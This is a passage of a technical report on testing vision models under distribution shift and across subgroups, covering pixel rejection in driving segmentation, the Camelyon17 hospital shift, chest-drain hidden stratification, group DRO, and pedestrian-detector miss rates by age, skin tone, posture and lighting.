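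The objection therefore seems right about how to evaluate a monitor, but it is not a reason to leave unknown objects out of the test. It is sensible to report separate figures for errors on familiar inputs, errors in changed conditions, and unknown objects, since a pooled figure depends on how many of each the test happens to include.

### Rejecting doubtful outputs

Any monitor that rejects outputs trades coverage against risk. Coverage is the share of outputs that the system accepts, and risk is the share of errors among the accepted ones. If a model gets 1,000 of 10,000 pixels wrong, accepting everything gives 100% coverage and 10% risk. Rejecting the 2,000 most doubtful pixels might remove 800 of the errors, which leaves 200 among 8,000, a risk of 2.5% at 80% coverage. Rejecting 3,000 more might remove another 150, for a risk of 1% at 50% coverage. Later rejections lose more coverage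 for each error removed, and how quickly this loss grows depends on how well the doubt score singles out errors.

With its threshold set to accept 95% of correctly labelled pixels, BRAVO's winning model also accepted 38.8% of wrongly labelled ones. If 10% of all pixels were wrong, then out of every 10,000 pixels the model would accept 8,550 correct ones and 388 wrong ones. Risk would fall from 10% to 4.3%, at 89% coverage.

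*Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets* (Henriksson, Berger and colleagues, 2023) tested the rejection of doubtful pixels on three segmentation networks trained on Cityscapes. The doubt score was the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far the network's response to a pixel lies from the typical response for the predicted class, relative to the normal spread. On four driving datasets, including ones not used in training, rejecting distant pixels drastically reduced risk but also lowered coverage. This is a practical answer to Guérin and colleagues, because a score designed to find OOD inputs proved useful for removing errors.

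A threshold chosen on familiar data may not result in the same risk on other data. *Model-Agnostic Uncertainty-Aware Semantic Segmentation with Conformal Risk Guarantees for Scene Understanding* found that a shift in the data weakens both the filtering of uncertain pixels and conformal risk control, a statistical method that sets the threshold to keep expected risk below a chosen limit. The paper recommends continuous monitoring and recalibration. Patel and Jung had the same problem in their lidar experiments when they reused thresholds in rain and at far distances.

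Pixel coverage can also make a dangerous rejection look minor. A pedestrian in a box 40 pixels wide and 110 high covers at most 4,400 of the 2.1 million pixels in a Cityscapes image. Rejecting all of them lowers coverage by 0.2 percentage points and, if some had the wrong label, also lowers the measured risk. Whether the car then brakes depends on how the planner treats regions marked "unsure". If it treats them as possible obstacles, the car may stop for shadows. If it treats them as empty road, the rejection makes it miss a pedestrian the model was only unsure about.

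## Medical images: new hospitals and unlabelled patient subgroups

Hospitals stain tissue and operate scanners differently, so using a medical model at a new hospital can expose it to a condition shift. Patients also differ in ways that labels such as "tumor" or "collapsed lung" do not record. A study of tissue slides measures the first problem, and a study of X-rays measures the second.

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of ten datasets for testing models under realistic changes in the data, describes both problems with one formula. It treats the data as a mixture of domains, such as hospitals or patient groups, where domain *d* has share *q<sub>d</sub>*. In "domain generalization", the test domains have a share of zero in training, so their images are OOD inputs. In "subpopulation shift", every test domain is present in training, but some have small shares, like this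 report's underrepresented subgroups.

### A tumor detector at a fifth hospital

The WILDS version of the Camelyon17 dataset contains about 450,000 small images cut from 50 microscope slides of lymph nodes, ten from each of five Dutch hospitals. The model receives a 96 × 96 pixel image and has to determine whether the central 32 × 32 pixels contain any breast cancer tissue. The labels come from tumor outlines that pathologists drew by hand. Half the images in each part of the dataset show tumor, so guessing is 50% accurate.

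Koh and colleagues trained a standard image network on images from three hospitals, used a fourth to choose settings and decide when to stop training, and tested it on the fifth. They picked the fifth because its images looked the most different. They repeated the training ten times with different random seeds, which determine the starting weights and the order of the images.

| Images | Slides | Number of images | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation over ten runs |
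|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals 1–3, training | 30 | 302,436 | – | – |
| Hospitals 1–3, held-out images | the same 30 | 33,560 | 93.2% | 5.2 points |
| Hospital 4, validation | 10 | 34,904 | 84.9% | 3.1 points |
| Hospital 5, test | 10 | 85,054 | 70.3% | 6.4 points |

The error rate rises from 6.8% at the familiar hospitals to 29.7% at the fifth. Accuracy alone does not show how many of these errors are missed tumors and how many are false alarms.

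Scores at the fifth hospital have a standard deviation of 6.4 points, so two networks that differ only in their random seed could easily score 64% and 77% there. Scores vary much less at the fourth hospital, so they give little indication of this spread. Koh and colleagues found that some runs did well at both familiar and new hospitals, but that there was no reliable way to identify those runs from the training and validation data. They therefore ask for ten runs with each submission on Camelyon17, where three suffice for the other datasets. Even ten runs capture only the variation in training. The test set is another source of uncertainty, because all 85,054 images come from ten slides at one hospital, and images from the same slide are related much like frames from the same video.

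The drop of 22.9 points may overstate the effect of changing hospitals, because the held-out images in the second row come from the same slides as the training images, and new parts of familiar slides are easier for the network than a new patient at a familiar hospital. The fifth hospital's slides might also be inherently harder. To check this, Koh and colleagues moved one of its ten slides into the training set and tested on the other nine. Accuracy rose from 71.0% to 82.9%, although the extra slide added less than 2% to the training data. The network can evidently learn to read the fifth hospital's slides, so most of the drop seems to come from its unfamiliarity with them.

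The main unfamiliar feature in images from a new hospital is color. Pathologists dye tissue to make its structure visible, and the resulting color varies between laboratories. Koh and colleagues cite work on the same slides in which varying the colors of the training images closed the performance gap between familiar and new hospitals. A developer who knows the cause of a shift may therefore be able to remove it easily. WILDS has a separate leaderboard track that forbids color-specific techniques, to test whether general-purpose methods work without that knowledge.

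WILDS includes only datasets on which accuracy drops substantially, so these results do not measure the typical drop in accuracy when a model is moved to a new place. Koh and colleagues also tested object recognition in driving scenes from different locations, but left it out because the change of location caused no appreciable drop.

*Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) uses Camelyon17 to test whether a model's confidence stays accurate at new hospitals. It claims to follow the official split but lists 69,137 validation and 78,301 test images. These counts don't match the official ones, so readers should check the split before comparing its results with those of other papers.

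### Collapsed lungs with and without a drain

In a pneumothorax, air collects between the lung and the chest wall and the lung collapses. Doctors commonly treat it by inserting a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out and is easy to see on an X-ray. X-rays taken after treatment has begun still have the label "pneumothorax", so a network trained on them can score well by recognizing the tube.

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) found this problem in a widely copied model. The study used CXR14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients, and an existing network that reproduced a well-known published result. A radiologist reviewed the network's errors and found that many of the pneumothoraces it had missed had no chest drain. The radiologist then labeled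 the test images for drains and found one in 80% of the pneumothorax cases.

The network's AUROC for pneumothorax was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. This means a randomly chosen case with a drain scored lower than a comparison image without pneumothorax about 6% of the time, and a case without a drain about 23% of the time. Weighting 0.94 and 0.77 by 80% and 20% gives 0.91 instead of 0.87, so the three figures are probably not all based on the same comparison images. When the network flagged pneumothorax, it was correct 90% of the time in images with a drain and 60% of the time in images without, but these percentages also depend on how common the disease is in each group.

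A pneumothorax can kill if untreated but is usually harmless once treated. A hospital would therefore want such a model mainly to find untreated patients, but the model performs worst on them. Hardly any new arrivals would have a drain, so 0.77 would be the relevant score for screening them. The published 0.87 comes from a test set in which four out of five patients were already receiving treatment.

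Oakden-Rayner and colleagues use the term "hidden stratification" for the general problem of a class containing unlabeled subsets on which a model performs differently. Rarity is only one cause of these differences. In MURA, a set of limb X-rays labeled "normal" or "abnormal", a network reached an AUROC of 0.91 overall. It reached 0.98 on images showing metal hardware, which made up only 11% of the abnormal cases, because screws and plates are easy to see. It reached only 0.76 on degenerative joint disease, which made up 43%. Its signs are subtle, and the original labels marked only 60% of its cases as abnormal, so the network had learned from many mislabeled examples. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues think this weakness would rarely harm a patient, because the disease is seldom an urgent or unexpected finding.

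### Worst-group accuracy and training for it

Suppose that testers have labeled *m* groups, and let *a<sub>g</sub>* be the probability that the model is right on a random case from group *g*. Worst-group accuracy is the smallest of these values:

worst-group accuracy = min(*a*<sub>1</sub>, *a*<sub>2</sub>, …, *a<sub>m</sub>*).

The model's accuracy at any hospital is the average of these values weighted by exposure, so it cannot be lower than the smallest *a<sub>g</sub>*, the worst-group accuracy, whatever the mix of groups. This minimum is no longer guaranteed if some patients belong to none of the groups, or if the cases within a group change, as they may at a new hospital.

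A tester has only estimates of each *a<sub>g</sub>*, and the smallest of many noisy estimates tends to be too low. If a model's true accuracy is 90% in each of 20 groups, and it is tested on 50 patients from each, the lowest measured accuracy will average about 81%. Even if the model makes no errors on a group of 50, the 3/*n* bound supports only the claim that its error rate for that group is below 6%.

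Ordinary training minimizes the average loss, which measures how far the model's output is from the correct label. Suppose 80% of pneumothorax cases have a drain and an average loss of 0.2, while the other 20% have no drain and an average loss of 0.9. The overall average is 0.34. A change to the network that lowers the first group's loss by 0.05 and raises the second's by 0.15 lowers the overall average by 0.01, so ordinary training would make that change even though the model would do worse on the untreated patients.

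Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) minimizes the loss of the worst group instead, so it would not favor that change, which raises the largest loss from 0.9 to 1.05. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) derives the method from a worst possible test set. It considers every mixture of the known groups and trains the network to minimize its loss on the mixture where that loss is highest. Since the loss of a mixture is a weighted average of the group losses, the worst mixture consists entirely of the group with the highest loss. Allowing distributions other than mixtures would protect against more kinds of change, but training might then reduce the network's performance to guard against cases that will never occur.

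Switching abruptly between groups would make training unstable, so the usual procedure keeps a weight for each group and adjusts it gradually:

1. Compute the current loss of each group on a batch of training images.
2. Multiply each group's weight by *e* raised to the power of a step size times that loss, then rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
3. Adjust the network to reduce the weighted sum of the group losses.
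4. Repeat with the next batch.

If two groups start with equal weights and have losses of 0.2 and 0.9, a step size of 1 (larger than anyone would use) changes the weights to 33% and 67%. The network now learns mostly from cases without a drain. Once the loss on these cases falls below the loss on the others, the weights start to move back. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) explains that training should ideally end with the same loss in every group, and that this requires similar label quality across groups. If many labels in one group are wrong, as with degenerative joint disease in MURA, that group's loss stays high, and the procedure keeps pushing the network to memorize the wrong labels.

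Another difficulty is that large networks can fit nearly every training image. The training loss then approaches zero in all groups, which leaves the procedure nothing to balance, even though the network may still do badly on new images from the rare group. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* finds that the gap between training and test performance on the worst group stays large without strong regularization, which limits how closely the network can fit its training data. Koh and colleagues used early stopping for the same purpose.

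In their experiments, group DRO helped on a dataset of online comments, where the task was to recognize abuse and the groups were the demographics mentioned. Ordinary training had an average accuracy of 92.2% but a worst-group accuracy of 56.0%, which group DRO raised to 70.0%. It did not help on Camelyon17, where the groups were the three training hospitals. Accuracy at the fifth hospital was 68.4% with group DRO and 70.3% with ordinary training, a difference well within the variation between runs. The method gives no reason to expect an improvement there, since the fifth hospital is not a mixture of the three training hospitals.

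Group DRO also needs a group label for every training image, and CXR14 had none for drains. *Just train twice* (JTT) avoids this by training once, giving more weight to the images the network got wrong, and training again. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) retrains only the network's last layer, which needs far fewer group labels. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) says both methods reduce the labeling burden, but argues that such methods still tend to assume someone can define the relevant groups. It presents CAPRA, a method for exposing subgroups in medical images when the records needed to define them are missing or incomplete.

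### Searching for subgroups nobody labeled

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues compare three ways of finding hidden subgroups. In *schema completion*, experts list the subgroups in advance and label them in the test data. A radiologist did this for a hip fracture model that found 98.1% of all fractures. The model found only 91.1% of fractures through the neck of the thighbone and 90.0% of subtle ones. It missed about four of the 38 subtle cases, so the true miss rate for that group could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 25%. Schema completion can find only subgroups that the experts think of, and a new treatment can make their list out of date.

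In *error auditing*, an expert looks for patterns in the model's mistakes, which is how the chest drain problem was discovered. The expert doesn't need to anticipate a subgroup but has to recognize it, and may overlook a dangerous one that accounts for only a few errors.

In slice discovery, which Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call algorithmic measurement, a program does the first search for subgroups. A neural network turns each image into a list of numbers, its embedding, before assigning a class, and images that the network treats alike have similar embeddings. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues sorted the embeddings of all test images in one class into two to five clusters with *k*-means, which repeatedly assigns each image to the nearest cluster center and moves the centers until they settle. For each number of clusters, they took the two clusters with the greatest difference in error rate,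 ignoring clusters of 100 images or fewer. Of these pairs, they kept the one whose centers were farthest apart. A person must then look at the images to work out what distinguishes the clusters.

They tested the method on three subgroups that they already knew about.

| Subgroup | Share in the high-error cluster | Share in the low-error cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Chest drains (CXR14) | 17% | 84% |
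| Metal hardware (MURA) | 29% | 26% |
| Degenerative joint disease (MURA) | 12% | 8% |

The method clearly separated the drains, and a radiologist comparing the two clusters would probably have noticed them. It failed on both MURA subgroups, even though the network's AUROC for them differed by 0.22. Three subgroups are too few to estimate a general success rate, and drains are unusually conspicuous. A test on known subgroups also can't show how many unknown ones the method would miss. Because the method selects clusters with different error rates, some of the gap between them arises by chance. Testers should therefore label the suspected subgroup in new images and measure the error rate again.

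Later methods also cluster embeddings, and *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) identifies a weakness in this. Training encourages a network to ignore details irrelevant to the diagnosis, such as small differences in how a scanner forms an image. If the embedding no longer contains those details, clustering cannot group images by them, even when they cause errors. The drain was easier to find because the network relied on it, so the embedding had to represent it. Patient records often don't help find these subtler failures either, because they rarely describe signal quality, and OOD detectors may not respond to such small changes. The paper therefore looks for failures in the spectral domain, which describes an image by its coarse and fine patterns.

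### Does accuracy at a new hospital follow ordinary accuracy?

Testing is much simpler when the model that scores best on familiar data also scores best on unfamiliar data, and *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) reports that this is often so. Across many models, accuracy on out-of-distribution inputs correlated strongly with ordinary accuracy for satellite images, wildlife photographs and variants of two standard image collections. When the two accuracies are plotted against each other on probit-transformed axes, the points lie close to a straight line. The probit transform converts an accuracy into a position on the normal distribution, so that 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2.

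Models can still lose accuracy on unfamiliar images when their transformed ordinary and OOD accuracies fall on a line. Suppose the transformed OOD accuracy is always the transformed ordinary accuracy minus 1. A model with 84.1% accuracy on familiar images then has 50% on unfamiliar ones, and a model with 97.7% has 84.1%. The better model still loses 13.6 points, but improving ordinary accuracy is a sensible way to improve OOD accuracy too.

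*Accuracy on the Line* reports a weaker correlation on Camelyon17. Koh and colleagues' mean results for four training methods illustrate the problem. Two of these methods, CORAL and IRM, encourage a network to rely on features that work the same way at every training hospital.

| Training method | Hospitals 1–3 | Hospital 4 | Hospital 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.2% | 84.9% | 70.3% |
| Group DRO | 93.7% | 85.5% | 68.4% |
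| IRM | 91.6% | 86.2% | 64.2% |
| CORAL | 95.4% | 86.2% | 59.5% |

CORAL has the best score at the familiar hospitals, ties for the best at the fourth and is worst at the fifth, almost 11 points behind ordinary training. That gap is more than three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance in the ten runs. The differences at the fourth hospital are small enough to be chance. Choosing CORAL based on the first two columns would have been reasonable, but it would have given a developer the worst model for the fifth hospital.

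*Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) also found no linear correlation between ordinary and OOD accuracy on Camelyon17, and none on the wildlife photographs that *Accuracy on the Line* had counted as a success. It offers a way to check for the line without labels from the new hospital. The tester runs pairs of models on the same images and records how often they agree. On six of eight datasets, ordinary and OOD accuracy were strongly correlated, and ordinary and OOD agreement followed a line with the same slope and intercept. On Camelyon17 and the wildlife photographs, agreement did not follow a line either. If agreement at a new hospital does not follow a line, the developer has good reason to distrust predictions from the ordinary score and to pay for labels there. But the rule is an empirical regularity, so a good fit does not guarantee that the prediction is right.

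The correlation can even turn negative. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) trained models on handwritten digits whose colors were weakly linked to the correct answer, and gave some training images wrong labels. The OOD test had correct labels and a weaker link between color and digit. Models that did better on ordinary data also did better on the OOD test when few training labels were wrong, but did worse when many were. Satellite images with wrong labels produced the same reversal, which disappeared when the labels were clean or when training stopped before the network had fitted all the wrong labels.

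Medical datasets can contain both misleading features and label errors. For example, a chest drain is linked to the diagnosis but isn't part of the disease, and MURA's labels miss 40% of degenerative joint disease cases. *Accuracy on the wrong line* did not test medical images, so the reversal it reports may or may not occur there. Still, a rise in average performance on CXR14 would be poor evidence of progress on untreated patients.

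### What the FDA's draft guidance asks for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices that contain such models. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), the FDA has authorized about 1,450 of them, mostly in radiology, cardiology and neurology. Most came to market through the 510(k) pathway, which requires a device to be substantially equivalent to one already on sale.

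The FDA's main text on testing subgroups is *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, which the agency published as a draft in January 2025 and has not yet finalized. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reported on October 2, 2026 that finalizing it is among the agency's top priorities for fiscal 2027. A year earlier, it was on the FDA's B-list of documents to publish if resources permit. The guidance will be nonbinding even when it is final.

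According to FDA Law Blog's *AI May Make Your Device More Efficient* (2025), the FDA's draft guidance recommends that manufacturers validate a device on data from sites that did not supply the training data, and decide before the test how they will analyze subgroups. The subgroups should generally include sex, gender, age, race, ethnicity, disease variables, clinical site and data acquisition equipment. The draft defines bias as a tendency to produce incorrect results "in a systematic, but sometimes unforeseeable way" (quoted in Orrick's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2025).

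A manufacturer who followed these recommendations would be more likely to catch the Camelyon17 problem, because a test at another hospital revealed it. Testing at only one other hospital would not be enough, because a test at the fourth hospital alone would have suggested an accuracy of 85%. Separate results for each hospital would at least show how much accuracy varies between them.

Chest drains are harder to catch. The analysis would include them only if the manufacturer thought of them in advance, perhaps as a disease variable, and the usual patient records might not mention them. Choosing the subgroups beforehand prevents a manufacturer from reporting only those with good results, but the radiologist found the drains by reviewing errors afterwards. A sound test needs both steps, with new data to confirm anything found in the error review.

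Under finalized FDA guidance, a manufacturer can include a plan for future changes in its application and later update the model within that plan without applying again (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). An update can raise overall accuracy by improving results for the many patients with drains while worsening them for the few without, so the plan should require retesting each subgroup after an update.

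## Pedestrian detectors tested by age, skin tone and posture

Most street datasets label a pedestrian only with a box and the word "person", so testers who want to know whether a detector misses children more often than adults have to add age labels themselves. Several research groups have added labels for age, gender, skin tone and posture, and they found that detectors miss children much more often than adults. Their results on skin tone seem to conflict, but much of the conflict comes from differences in how they matched boxes and chose images.

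### Building a subgroup test

In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested eight published detectors, four that recognize many kinds of object and four that specialize in pedestrians. The 8,311 test images come from four datasets. CityPersons and the day and night halves of EuroCity Persons show European streets, and BDD100K shows American ones.

Two annotators independently marked each pedestrian as male or female and as child or adult, and an arbitrator helped them settle disagreements. They labeled only people at least 50 pixels tall with little or no occlusion, because age and gender are hard to judge in smaller or half-hidden figures. This gave 591 children and 19,524 adults. The skin tone analysis used existing BDD100K labels for 2,724 lighter-skinned and 789 darker-skinned people, because the European images showed too few people with dark skin.

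Because so few of the pedestrians are children, annotators can have high raw agreement by chance. Two people who each say "adult" at random 97% of the time will agree on about 94% of cases. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. If the two annotators agree on 99% of cases, kappa is (0.99 − 0.942)/(1 − 0.942), or about 0.83. Li and colleagues report kappa values between 0.80 and 0.93.

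The testers then run each detector and match its boxes to the labeled people. A person counts as found if a box overlaps theirs with an IoU above 50%, and the testers compute a miss rate for each slice. They can't compute precision for each slice, because false detections don't match any labeled person and so have no age, skin tone or posture label.

A two-proportion z-test then checks whether two miss rates differ by more than chance would explain:

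z = (*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>2</sub>) / √( *p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*<sub>1</sub> + 1/*n*<sub>2</sub>) ),

where *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> are the miss rates of groups with *n*<sub>1</sub> and *n*<sub>2</sub> people, and *p* is the miss rate of both groups together. A value beyond ±1.96 is significant at the usual 5% level. The detector Faster R-CNN missed 26.06% of children and 5.24% of adults, which gives a z of about 21. The test treats people as independent, although a family crossing the road together in one photograph is not. That hardly matters when z is 21, but it could matter for small gaps. Li and colleagues also repeated every experiment ten times, which cannot reduce the uncertainty about which people happened to be in the photographs.

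### Miss rates by age, skin tone and time of day

| Detector | Adults missed | Children missed | Lighter skin missed | Darker skin missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOX | 12.6% | 42.5% | 5.2% | 3.8% |
| RetinaNet | 14.4% | 44.3% | 8.3% | 4.4% |
| Faster R-CNN | 5.2% | 26.1% | 5.9% | 3.3% |
| Cascade R-CNN | 5.1% | 26.6% | 5.2% | 3.0% |
| ALFNet | 36.6% | 53.5% | 42.6% | 44.0% |
| CSP | 37.7% | 50.4% | 61.4% | 64.8% |
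| MGAN | 33.6% | 46.5% | 52.9% | 54.9% |
| PRNet | 44.7% | 61.3% | 59.7% | 59.4% |
| Average | 23.75% | 43.89% | 30.15% | 29.71% |

On average, the detectors missed 43.89% of children and 23.75% of adults, so a child was about 1.8 times as likely to go undetected. The gap between children and adults was significant in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and dataset, where chance alone would produce one or two. It remained when Li and colleagues removed up to 80% of the adults from the test set. The larger number of adults in the test set therefore doesn't explain the gap, but a shortage of children in the training data still could.

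On average, the detectors missed lighter-skinned people more often than darker-skinned people by only 0.44 points, but the direction of the gap varied between detectors. All four general detectors missed lighter-skinned people more often, three of them significantly, by 2.2 to 3.9 points. Three of the four specialized pedestrian detectors missed darker-skinned people more often, by 1.4 to 3.4 points, but none of those differences was significant. The detectors missed women more often than men by an average of 1.19 points, which was not significant.

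Darkness raised the miss rate for everyone:

| Average miss rate | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 17.24% | 33.20% |
| Women | 17.32% | 36.57% |
| Adults | 18.80% | 37.72% |
| Children | 41.25% | 63.20% |
| Lighter skin | 27.31% | 47.17% |
| Darker skin | 27.16% | 44.01% |

The gender gap was negligible by day but grew to 3.37 points at night, when six of the eight detectors missed significantly more women than men. The skin-tone gap grew to 3.16 points, with lighter-skinned people again missed more often, but on average this gap was not significant. The gap between children and adults widened from 22.45 points by day to 25.48 at night, when the detectors missed nearly two in three children, the highest miss rate in the table. But the ratio of the children's miss rate to the adults' fell from 2.2 to 1.7, because the detectors also missed many more adults at night. Whether darkness makes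 a detector less fair to children therefore depends on the measure.

### Why the 2019 study found a gap for darker skin

Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern (2019), in *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection*, found that detectors did worse on people with darker skin. They used the Fitzpatrick scale, which describes how easily skin burns in the sun, to divide pedestrians in BDD100K into types 1–3 (lighter) and 4–6 (darker). They kept only people whose bounding boxes covered at least 10,000 pixels, because even a single annotator labeled smaller ones inconsistently. They labeled the validation images themselves. For the training images, they had three online workers label each pedestrian and accepted a label if two agreed.

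The study's main comparison covers eight detectors that were trained on COCO and had not seen any of the BDD100K images. The table gives their average precision (AP) for pedestrians with lighter and darker skin under two matching rules.

| BDD100K images | People (lighter / darker) | AP at IoU 0.5 | AP at IoU 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation set | 387 / 100 | 92.0% / 91.4% | 67.1% / 55.9% |
| Training set | 2,724 / 789 | 90.7% / 93.2% | 62.0% / 62.2% |
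| Training set without occluded people | 1,855 / 570 | 94.6% / 95.1% | 68.6% / 65.1% |

The 11.2-point gap in the validation set appears only when boxes must fit tightly, and it almost vanishes at an IoU of 0.5, the threshold Li and colleagues used. The detectors found darker-skinned people about as reliably but drew less accurate boxes around them. Some of the inaccuracy may come from the labels, since BDD100K's boxes often include a suitcase or umbrella that COCO's leave out. If the labeled box is 100 pixels wide with the suitcase and the detector's box is equally tall but 70 pixels wide without it, the IoU is 0.7, which passes the looser threshold but fails the stricter one. The labels can't explain the whole gap, because a detector trained on BDD100K itself still showed a gap of 6.3 points. A loose box can matter for safety if a system uses the point where the box meets the road to estimate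 a person's distance.

The validation set is also small. Wilson and colleagues calculate that 100 people determine the average precision for darker skin only to within 17 points, and that confirming a true gap of 5 points would take about 4,000 darker-skinned and 12,000 lighter-skinned people. When they tested the COCO-trained detectors on the training set, which has seven times as many people, the gap disappeared, but it returned at 3.5 points once they removed occluded people.

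The 2,724 and 789 people in that training set match the numbers in *Bias Behind the Wheel*, so the two studies evidently tested the same pedestrians. At an IoU of 0.5, neither found a disadvantage for darker skin on average in that set. The studies' headlines conflict more than their data. In the title of an earlier version of their paper, Li and colleagues warned that dark-skinned people are at more risk on the street, and Pathiraja, Liu and Senanayake (2024) cite the paper under that title in *Fairness in Autonomous Driving*. A summary of the study, *Children and people with darker skin face higher street risks*, has a similar message. The later version of the paper, which reports a gap of 0.44 points, does not support the claim about darker skin.

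Wilson and colleagues also tried a remedy, counting errors on darker-skinned people three times as heavily in training. This raised the strict average precision from 53.5% to 58.3% for darker-skinned people and from 59.8% to 63.4% for lighter-skinned people, so the gap narrowed by only about a point.

### Size and light as confounders

A confounder is a third factor that differs between the groups and also affects detection. For example, a detector might miss 30% of people with small bounding boxes and 5% of people with large ones, regardless of age. If 80% of children and 40% of adults have small boxes, it will miss 25% of children and 15% of adults. Comparing children and adults with boxes of the same size would show no gap.

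Children fill fewer pixels than adults at the same distance. If a 1.7-metre adult is 100 pixels tall, a 1.1-metre child is 65. Li and colleagues found that the bounding boxes of children and of undetected pedestrians were both mostly small, and suggested size as a likely cause of the gap in miss rates between children and adults. But they did not compare children and adults whose boxes were equally tall, so size may explain all of the gap or only part of it.

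An engineer needs to know whether size explains the gap, because if it does, a sharper camera may close it, and if not, the detector may need more children in its training data. The cause matters less for the safety of a child in the road. Children are smaller than adults, so the relevant miss rate is the one for children at a given distance, such as 30 metres, with no adjustment for size. The 50-pixel minimum also leaves some of this danger unmeasured. If an adult shrinks to 50 pixels at 34 metres from the camera, a child does so at 22 metres, and the test leaves out every child farther away.

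The overall gap between children's and adults' miss rates, 20.14 points, is smaller than both the daytime gap and the nighttime gap. The published rates imply that 26% of the adults but only 12% of the children were in night images, so darkness raised the adults' overall miss rate more. If the same share of children had been in night images, their miss rate would be about 47%, and the gap would be about 23 points.

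Where footage is recorded can also create a gap. Suppose a team filmed one neighborhood mostly at night and another mostly by day. A detector that works worse in the dark would then look worse in the first neighborhood, and on any group more common there. According to *ICON²* (2023), fairness studies of driving scenes had only observed gaps across attributes such as skin tone, and lacked a consistent method for separating out confounders.

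### Posture, with box height held in check

Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, avoided most of the manual labeling by computing attributes from existing annotations. The dataset marks 17 joints on each of 194,909 pedestrians in 31 European cities. A program classified legs as "aligned" if neither knee bent by more than 12 degrees and the legs were close together, which usually means the person is standing still. It classified elbows by the angle of the arm and took the direction each person faced from the dataset.

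The tests covered eight detectors at four confidence thresholds. At a threshold of 0.25, the average miss rate was 22.5%. It was 6.8 points higher for people with aligned legs than for the rest, and 4.9 points higher for people with straight elbows than for those with bent ones. People seen from the side, who are often crossing the road, had a miss rate 3.0 points higher than people facing the car and 6.3 points higher than people facing away. Hiding a hip, knee or ankle, as a parked car typically does, raised the miss rate by 21.1 points on average, compared with 12.2 for an arm or shoulder joint and 4.7 for the eyes, ears or nose.

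With almost 195,000 people, even a trivial difference is statistically significant, so the study also reports an effect size, Cohen's *h*:

*h* = 2 arcsin √*p*<sub>1</sub> − 2 arcsin √*p*<sub>2</sub>.

A 5-point difference in miss rate gives a larger Cohen's *h* when misses are rare. Miss rates of 10% and 5% give an *h* of 0.19, while rates of 50% and 45% give 0.10. By convention, an *h* of 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The average *h* was 0.16 for aligned legs and about 0.55 for a hidden ankle. The average miss rates for children and adults in *Bias Behind the Wheel* would give 0.43, although the images and detectors differ.

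Khoshkdahan and colleagues checked whether size explained these gaps by repeating the analysis with only people taller than 110 pixels, about half of the total. Every posture gap kept its direction, and none of the averages changed by more than 1.5 points. Differences in height seem to explain little of the effect of posture. The control is fairly coarse, since heights still vary above 110 pixels, and a person with legs together also has a narrower outline at the same height. The study did not test age or skin tone, so it does not show how much of the gap for children would remain under the same control.

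Gaps also depend on the threshold. ALFNet's miss rate rose from 7% with no threshold to 61% at a threshold of 0.75. For one version of YOLOv12, the gap for aligned legs grew from 4.6 to 15.7 points over the same range. Cascade R-CNN, which missed the fewest people, also had the smallest gaps.

### Skin tone in artificial darkness and fog

Pathiraja and colleagues tested DETR, a transformer-based detector, on FACET, a collection of general photographs with skin-tone labels on a ten-step scale. They simulated darkness by multiplying all pixel values by a factor between 0 and 1. Recall fell for every skin tone as the images got darker, and at every brightness level it was highest for the lightest skin and lowest for the darkest. Recall was still generally higher for lighter skin when they drew 1,000 people at random for each tone.

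When the researchers kept only images in which everyone had the same skin tone, the result reversed, and the detector did better on darker skin by every measure except its average confidence in correct detections. They suspect that the mix of people in a scene affects how the detector distributes its boxes and confidence. The filter may also have removed most of the crowded scenes, where detection is harder. Either way, the direction of the gap depended on which photographs they included. In photographs that annotators had marked as naturally dim, recognition was about equal for lighter and darker skin, while in good light it was better for lighter skin. Dimming every pixel equally is also a poor simulation of a street at night, because it leaves out headlights and camera noise.

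Pathiraja and colleagues made a cleaner comparison in the driving simulator CARLA, where they could change the pedestrian or the fog and keep the town the same. Gender and skin tone made little difference, but DETR consistently did worse on small bodies. The largest difference in recall between body sizes was 9.45 points in clear air and 4.95 in the thickest fog. Detection got worse for everyone as the gap shrank, so the smaller gap was not an improvement for children. Close to the car, body size made no difference to the detector's confidence in its correct detections, which fits the idea that much of the gap comes from the pedestrian's size in pixels.

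### Crossed attributes and nearly empty slices

A child who steps out from behind a parked car at night belongs to three difficult subgroups at once. *Bias Behind the Wheel* includes almost no such children, because its annotators skipped people who were more than slightly occluded. Of the 20,115 people with age labels, 591 were children, and the published percentages are consistent with 71 of them appearing at night. If a third of those 71 were partly hidden, that would leave 24 children, and their miss rate would have a margin of error of about 19 percentage points either way. At the same rates, collecting 200 such children would take about 170,000 labeled pedestrians.

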